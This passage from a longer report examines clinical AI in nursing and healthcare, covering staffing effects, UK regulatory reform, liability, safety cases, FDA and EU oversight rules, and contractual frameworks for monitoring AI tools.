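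Nurses are often open to help. Joe-Ann Fergus, who heads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, says in Cuffari's *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges* (2026) that practising clinicians are "desperate for anything that will give relief". But Cuffari also reports that some hospitals require nurses to verify the AI's recommendations and alerts. This adds to their work, and checking can take up much of the time a tool saves.

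### Hippocratic AI and the $9 nurse

Hippocratic AI sells AI agents that talk to patients by phone and do work usually done by nurses. It first advertised them at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 an hour for a registered nurse. The company has since dropped that comparison and now emphasises its services and its testing.

For phone calls alone, the agent is still cheaper if a nurse spends less than about 46 minutes of each hour reviewing its calls and dealing with patients it refers, because 46 minutes of a nurse's time costs about $31, which is the hourly price difference. The calculation leaves out the cost of errors, which could be the largest item. If a patient recovering from surgery mentioned a swollen calf in passing and the agent failed to recognise a possible blood clot, the harm to the patient could far outweigh the hospital's savings.

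The comparison between the $9 agent and a nurse's wage holds only for the hours that a nurse would have spent on the phone. During a shift on a ward, a nurse also examines patients, gives them medicines, helps them to the toilet and responds to emergencies, and the agent does none of this.

Neither the price nor the company's own testing is independent evidence that the agents are safe. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said "you cannot distinguish" AI nurses developed by one clinic from a human being. That is also weak evidence, because an agent can sound exactly like a nurse and still give bad advice. A useful trial would randomly assign patients to an AI call, a nurse's call or the hospital's usual follow-up, which may be no call at all. Independent clinicians would check the recordings for missed danger signs, and the investigators would count complications and returns to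 hospital. Comparing the agents with usual follow-up would test the best argument for them, and comparing them with nurses would show what a hospital loses if it uses them to cut staff.

### From a task to a job

If software does a fifth of a ward nurse's tasks, a hospital still cannot cut a fifth of the ward's nurses without consequences, because the ward needs people nearby for everything else. Shuler's colleagues were easier to replace because their whole department did one kind of work. When software and two doctors took over that work, the department lost all 12 jobs. Replacing a whole profession would be a much larger step, because someone would have to take over the judgement that links a nurse's tasks and train the people who handle what the software cannot do.

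National Nurses United wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead of relying on AI, and cites research suggesting that death rates are lower when each nurse has fewer patients. That research did not test AI, but it is relevant if a hospital uses an AI tool to justify giving each nurse more patients. Patients can then get less care even if the tool works.

Suppose six nurses look after 30 patients on a 12-hour shift and spend a combined 18 hours on paperwork. A new tool cuts the paperwork to nine hours. The hospital can keep all six nurses or remove one.

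| | Before the tool | Tool and six nurses | Tool and five nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Total nursing hours | 72 | 72 | 60 |
| Hours of paperwork | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Hours left for other work | 54 | 63 | 51 |
| Hours left per patient | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

With five nurses, each does less paperwork than before, and the hospital can truthfully say that the tool has reduced their burden. But patients get less nursing time than they did without the tool, because the hospital cut twelve nurse hours and the tool saved only nine.

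Software that calculates how many nurses a ward needs can have a similar effect, even though it does none of the nurses' work. Some hospitals use nurses' chart entries to estimate how ill patients are. National Nurses United objects that nurses rarely have time to chart as they go, so the data are often incomplete. Patients on a very busy ward might therefore look less ill than they are, and the software could recommend too few nurses where the shortage is worst.

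A count of layoffs would miss many staff cuts, because a hospital can also leave posts empty when people retire. Hospitals that introduce clinical AI tools could publish the number of patients per nurse on every shift, the posts they have deleted, and how much time nurses spend with patients, along with late medicines, falls and deaths. For comparison, they would need the same figures from wards without the tool, ideally with wards assigned at random, as in the CONCERN trial.

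Montefiore would need different figures, and the most obvious one, the success rate of appeals, could mislead. Suppose insurers refuse 1,000 claims. Nurses appeal 800 of the refusals and win 400, a success rate of 50%. Software appeals only the 400 easiest and wins 280, or 70%. The success rate is higher, but 120 fewer patients have their care covered. The hospital would therefore also have to publish the number of refusals it did not appeal and what happened to those patients.

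## Who checks clinical AI: the British reform and its American counterparts

Nurses can bargain over how their hospital uses AI, but they cannot test a product before it goes on sale or see how it performs in other hospitals. Regulators, hospital safety officers, accreditation bodies and courts do that work, mostly under rules lawmakers wrote for equipment that stays the same for years.

Britain is rewriting its rules for AI in healthcare. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, was also an investigator in the Nairobi trial. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations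 on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

### From one approval to continuing checks

Regulators currently check medical devices mainly before they go on sale. The Commission thought this unsuitable for AI, which can change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to the next. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that manufacturers themselves declare many AI devices to be Class I, the lowest risk class. They can then register the devices without an outside body examining the evidence. The Commission concluded that some of these devices may need more oversight.

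The Commission proposed authorising new AI models in stages, an approach that the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and tight limits, for example in hospitals that had shown they were ready for it. The manufacturer would gather evidence at this stage, and the MHRA would use it to decide whether to grant a fuller authorisation. Utah's staged scheme for prescription renewals is similar, but the state set patient numbers without setting a standard of performance for passing each stage. The MHRA will have to set both if its scheme is to be stricter.

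The Commission also wants manufacturers to be able to get planned software changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results the new version must achieve. Once the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes how the NHS tried the idea on an LLM tool. AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for testing new regulatory methods on real products.

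For a ward alert, such a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on recent patients if, in three test hospitals, the new version catches at least as many septic patients as the old one and raises no more false alarms. The plan would not let the manufacturer extend the alert to children, because that would be a new use. This would improve on what happened with DERM, whose maker changed the algorithm partway through a study, and on Doctronic's stated ability to "tune the system" so that it approves more renewals. But the regulator would approve a test rather than the new version, so a weak test could let a worse version through.

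Once a tool is released, the Commission wants continuous monitoring, regular performance reports and a clear process for manufacturers to disclose that it is getting worse. Patients and staff can already report problems with AI devices through the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for reporting side effects and faults, but many clinicians do not know that it covers AI, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information on particular devices, including harmful incidents.

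Monitoring will take staff and money. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* predicts that it will place a heavier burden on the organisations that provide and adopt AI, which would have to collect and respond to performance data. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI for NHS hospitals, reports that performance can change once a tool is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the sepsis and skin lesion studies support his claim.

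The Commission would make healthcare providers responsible for training their staff to use AI, and the government plans a "readiness toolbox" to help hospitals judge whether they are prepared for a tool. Training alone did not stop the doctors in the Pakistani trial from following wrong advice. The proposed enforcement powers, which include fines for companies that break the rules, could do more to change manufacturers' behaviour. A fine deters a company only if the regulator finds out about the failure, so enforcement also depends on the monitoring.

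### What is law and what is only planned

Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) sets out the timetable, and the table combines this timetable with the rules that already apply.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Device rules, including self-declared Class I | In force |
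| Manufacturers' duty to monitor devices and report serious incidents | In force in Great Britain since June 2025 |
| NHS clinical safety standards | In force in England |
| Advance approval of software changes | Draft guidance due by December 2026 |
| New rules on which software is a device, and in which class | Consultation due by spring 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | MHRA is exploring it |
| Stronger enforcement powers, training and readiness checks | Accepted, with a roadmap due by spring 2027 |
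| Reform of product liability | Law Commission plans a review |

The government says it is "exploring" staged authorisation, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). On 23 November, Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) described the detail of the new framework as still in development. A programme board will meet every three months to oversee the work.

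Some of the changes could reduce oversight. The government is considering exemptions for certain AI products, and the trade association techUK welcomes lighter checks where evidence shows that the risk is low (*Safe, Fast and Trusted*). Regulators have limited staff, so this is sensible if it frees them to examine riskier tools. But it will be hard to decide which products are low-risk. Under current MHRA guidance, an AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. If it leaves an allergy out of the summary and the clinician does not notice, the patient could still be seriously harmed. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has begun investigating such scribes in hospitals (*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026).

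### The public's condition of human oversight

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. They broadly supported AI in healthcare, provided that it meets strong safety standards, humans oversee it meaningfully, and patients know when and how it is used. Its written call for evidence drew 761 responses from individuals and organisations, who wanted AI to augment clinical decisions rather than replace the people making them. Of the respondents, 73% did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more monitoring after release.

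People choose whether to answer a call for evidence, so those percentages may not represent the public. The Commission also used nationally representative polling, and the Health Foundation held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Workshop participants' top priority was accuracy, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI at all.

The 12,000 responses and the workshops are good evidence of what people want, but not of whether oversight makes care safer. A patient's wish for accuracy can also conflict with the wish for human review. In the earlier worked example, adding a reviewer raised a good tool's error rate from 2% to 3.2%. The responses and workshops can't show how often this happens, because it depends on how many errors reviewers catch.

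*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a commentary from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a human in the loop can become "superficial" governance, where the person is nominally responsible for a decision that the software has in practice already made. The commentary proposes limits on the actions an AI can take, along with policies and evidence requirements that protect the points where people use their judgement.

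The government's ten priorities for the next year include risk controls, accountability and public confidence, but no rule against autonomous tools. In South East England, DERM already discharges some patients without a clinician looking at their images. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients wanted AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians", but she overstated the case when she said the recommendations delivered exactly that.

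### Who takes the blame

The Commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when an AI system goes wrong even though they had little control over it. It said they should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. A nurse can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring a patient who is plainly struggling to breathe, but not for failing to notice that a model misses more cases in her hospital than in the one where its developer tested it.

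Medical Protection, a membership organisation that defends and indemnifies doctors, welcomed the warning but called it "disappointing" that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. It says doctors can face a negligence claim whether they reject good AI advice or follow bad advice. The specialist in the thyroid nodule case described earlier had the same problem. Medical Protection has an interest in the outcome, because it would pay fewer claims if developers paid more, but the problem is real. In the call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group considered the liability framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it.

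The gap comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability. An injured person can win damages by proving that a defective product caused the injury, without proving that anyone was careless. Courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). A taskforce of legal experts thinks the Act would apply to AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge. By that reasoning, the Act might cover a sepsis model inside a bedside monitor but not the same model running in the hospital's record system.

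Without strict liability, a patient has to prove negligence. The court asks who owed the patient a duty of care, whether they fell below the required standard, and whether that caused the harm. The taskforce considers this flexibility an advantage, because the court can look at what the developer, the hospital and the doctor each did. But a patient may find it very hard to work out which of them made the mistake, particularly if the hospital set the alert threshold and the developer had updated the software a month before.

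Strict liability would help with that problem but would leave others. If a maker says its model catches 60% of septic patients, the model will miss the other 40% even when it works as described, so a missed case alone would not prove a defect. The patient would also have to show that an earlier alert would have changed the outcome. Reform would help patients most when a product performs far worse than its maker claimed. The European Union has already revised its product liability law to include software, and the new rules apply from 9 December 2026.

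Doctors in NHS hospitals face less financial risk than the phrase "liability sink" suggests, because NHS schemes normally pay damages for negligence by its staff. NHS Resolution, which runs those schemes, has published guidance on how they work when AI is involved. A doctor can still face a complaint or a hearing before the professional regulator, and private practitioners need their own cover.

The Commission addressed liability in part. It wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to state who is responsible for each risk control, so that frontline staff are not left with all the responsibility once a tool is in use. It also asked the health department to bring organisations together to make sure harmed patients can get redress. A contract can protect nurses if it obliges the hospital to check the tool and gives staff time to respond. But the patient is not a party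 to the contract, which binds only those who sign it.

### How a safety case works

A safety case sets out a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, the argument for that claim, and the evidence behind each step. For a ward alert, the claim might be that the alert is safe enough for adults on the general wards of one hospital. The argument might be that patients the alert misses will get the same checks as before, and that a false alarm leads only to an examination. The evidence would have to show that nurses keep up the checks and that no treatment starts automatically.

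England has two mandatory safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both must appoint a suitably trained, registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case report. Two standards are necessary because a safely designed product can be dangerous once installed. For example, the Nevada hospital where Adam Hart worked as an emergency nurse had linked a sepsis flag to a large dose of fluid. In England, a hazard like that would belong in the hospital's safety case, because the hospital chose the protocol.

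The following invented entries show what a hospital might write for a sepsis alert. In this example, the hospital has already run the alert silently for three months, and the alert caught 60% of septic patients.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence | Trigger for switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert misses a patient and staff feel reassured | Routine checks continue, and the screen never shows "low risk" | Silent run and monthly review of all septic patients | Alert catches 16 or fewer of 40 septic patients |
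| Alert leads to a dangerous treatment | A clinician examines the patient before any treatment starts | Rehearsals that include a dialysis patient | One patient receives treatment without an examination |
| Staff stop responding | Limit on alerts per nurse per shift | Response times from the record system | Staff answer fewer than 70% within 30 minutes for two weeks |
| Blood results stop reaching the software | Screen shows when data are missing | Test in which engineers cut the connection | Connection fails for more than an hour |

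Under the first trigger, the hospital switches off the alert if it catches 16 or fewer of 40 septic patients. If the alert still catches 60% of septic patients, it should catch about 24 of 40, and the probability of meeting the trigger is about 0.8%. The hospital would therefore rarely switch off a tool that was working as expected. If the alert's sensitivity had fallen to 33%, as low as that of Epic's first model at Michigan, the probability would be about 87%, so the hospital would usually notice after a single batch of 40 patients.

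The hospital has to find all 40 septic patients, including those the alert missed, so it cannot start from the list of alerts. Its safety officer would need to search diagnoses, blood cultures and transfers to intensive care. A hospital with 40 septic patients a month could apply the test monthly, but one with five would need eight months to reach 40.

Safety cases have a poor record when people write them to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and the work had become a paper exercise. A hospital that has already paid for a tool and announced it to staff could easily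 make the same mistake. Setting triggers before launch gives some protection, because the safety officer does not have to argue about what counts as bad performance after the figures come in.

### The American checks

In the United States, the FDA does not regulate some decision-support software as a medical device, because federal law has excluded it from the definition since 2016. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must display or analyse medical information and support a health professional's decision, but it must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

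In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that interprets this exemption more broadly. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. It previously expected exempt software to offer more than one option. IDx-DR remains a regulated device, because it analyses images and no clinician reviews the result.

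The exemption suits a tool that quotes a guideline and shows which of the patient's results triggered it, because a doctor can check that in a minute. It is harder to justify for a tool whose explanation is easy to read but does not show whether the tool is usually right. Doctors in the Pakistani trial could read ChatGPT's reasons and still followed wrong advice. Price criticised the system for leaving clinicians to find flaws they cannot see in a single case, and that criticism is therefore stronger now that the exemption is wider.

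Hospitals then have to check AI tools themselves. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, universities and technology companies. The two organisations ask hospitals to set up formal governance, protect patients' data, assess risk and bias, monitor tools after installation, report safety problems confidentially and train staff. The guidance is voluntary, though hospitals listen closely to the organisation that accredits them.

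A large university hospital may already have data scientists who can do this work, but a small rural hospital usually does not. Suppose checking one tool costs $100,000. That would be $2 per admission for a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year, but $50 for one with 2,000. Even with enough money, the small hospital would see too few cases to learn quickly whether the tool works.

Independent assurance laboratories could share that cost. CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of laboratories that would test products on data from many kinds of patients and publish the results, so that hospitals would not each have to start from nothing. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected that large technology companies and hospital systems could end up judging their competitors' products. This is a serious conflict of interest, because the same organisations often build AI, supply the data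 and buy the tools. A regulator could reduce it by choosing the laboratory for each product and requiring the laboratory to publish failures.

A laboratory also cannot tell a hospital how a tool will perform on its wards. Even if a laboratory had given Epic's second sepsis model a good overall grade, each hospital would still have had to find its own alert threshold. Central testing would be most useful for rejecting bad products early, before hundreds of small hospitals spend money testing them.

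The AMA has changed its emphasis since June, when its policies held that AI should only assist. Under the framework it released in October 2026, AI can have clinical authority only if evidence supports it. This position is easier to defend, because it gives developers something to prove and could in principle allow a system such as IDx-DR. It also implies that a tool's authority can be withdrawn if the evidence gets worse. The AMA cannot enforce the framework, so it will matter mainly if hospitals, insurers or states adopt it. In Utah, the equivalent rule would be a maximum error rate that Doctronic had to meet before each stage.

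### Europe's oversight duty

The European Union has gone furthest in making human oversight a legal duty. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, and with the authority that Hart lacked.

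Those duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Even when they do apply, a hospital could comply by appointing a trained reviewer without measuring how many errors that reviewer catches.

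### Promises that a tool can break

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which clinicians gain when they can follow a tool's reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which rests on evidence that the tool works. The FDA's exemption depends on intrinsic trust. In Kelly's view, clear reasoning encourages clinicians to try a tool, but evidence should decide whether a hospital uses it.

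Under Kelly's scheme, a developer makes three promises, and the developer and the hospital agree in advance what would count as breaking them.

| Promise | Evidence | Possible response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's stated risks match what happens | Accuracy and calibration figures | Recalibrate, investigate or suspend |
| It works for the groups it is meant for | The same figures for each group | Recalibrate, exclude a group or suspend |
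| It becomes less certain with unfamiliar patients | Measures of uncertainty, or how often it declines to answer | Retrain, test again or suspend |

Calibration means that the probabilities are right. If a tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. One common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, takes the gap between predicted and actual risk in each group, and averages the gaps according to the size of the groups:

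error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |predicted riskᵢ − actual riskᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of patients in group *i* and *N* is the total. Suppose a tool gives 800 patients a 5% risk, and 40 of them (5%) develop sepsis. It gives another 200 patients a 40% risk, and 50 of them (25%) develop it. The error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. All of it comes from the high-risk group, where the predictions are 15 points too high and where staff act on the score. A hospital should therefore also check each group separately, which it could do with Kelly's reliability diagrams.

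COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, already does something like what the third promise requires when it labels an unfamiliar case "indeterminate". It is less clear how an LLM could do this. Kelly designed the scheme mainly for models that sort patients into categories, and he mentions only early evidence that LLMs can report their own uncertainty.

The developer would produce the evidence. The hospital's managers and clinical safety officer would verify it every year, and whenever the tool is updated or the kind of patients changes. An annual check is too slow for a ward alert that staff act on every day. Kelly defines a breach mostly as a material change from the performance that the hospital validated at deployment or at the last approved update. That would detect drift, but a tool that was poor when the hospital accepted it could stay equally poor for years without a breach, so the hospital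 would also need a minimum standard.

Kelly says his "contract" is a professional agreement and does not define liability, so he leaves open who would pay for the checks and who would enforce the promises. The developer could pay, since it profits from the sale, but it should not choose who verifies the results. A hospital could write the promises into its purchase contract and withhold payment after a breach. In Britain, such terms would fit naturally under the Commission's recommendation on contracts, and the NHS could negotiate the same terms for many hospitals. A single small American hospital would have much less bargaining power with a company that also supplies its entire record system.

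Suspension also has to be practical. A hospital that has cut staff because of a tool may keep using it after a breach because it can no longer manage without it. The contract would therefore need to name who would do the work during a suspension.

### Which checks would catch a failure at a new hospital

Epic's first sepsis model performed much worse at Michigan than Epic had reported, which makes it a useful test of these arrangements. The table shows which check would have detected a tool with the same problem.

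| Check | Would it find the failure? | Does it rely on clinicians noticing? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own validation | No, because those results looked good | No |
| Independent laboratory | Only if its patients and definition of sepsis resembled the hospital's | No |
| Silent run at the new hospital | Yes, before anyone acts on an alert | No |
| Staged authorisation | Yes, if similar hospitals take part in the early stage | Partly |
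| Monitoring after release | Yes, if the hospital also counts missed cases | Partly |
| Advance approval of changes | No, unless the failure followed an update | No |
| FDA's condition that reasoning be reviewable | Unlikely | Yes |
| Trained reviewer under the EU rule | Unlikely, without combined figures | Yes |
| Liability | Only after harm, though the threat may make developers test more | No |

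Clinicians see false alarms, so they might well have noticed that most alerts were wrong. They would have been far less likely to notice the 67% of septic patients whom the model missed, because no alert appeared and doctors diagnosed many of those patients anyway. Only somebody who compared the alerts with a full list of septic patients could have found that figure.

A clinician's review is still a better check than a silent run for some mistakes. The sepsis flag on Hart's dialysis patient might well have counted as a success in a silent run, because the danger came from the hospital's fluid protocol, not the alert.
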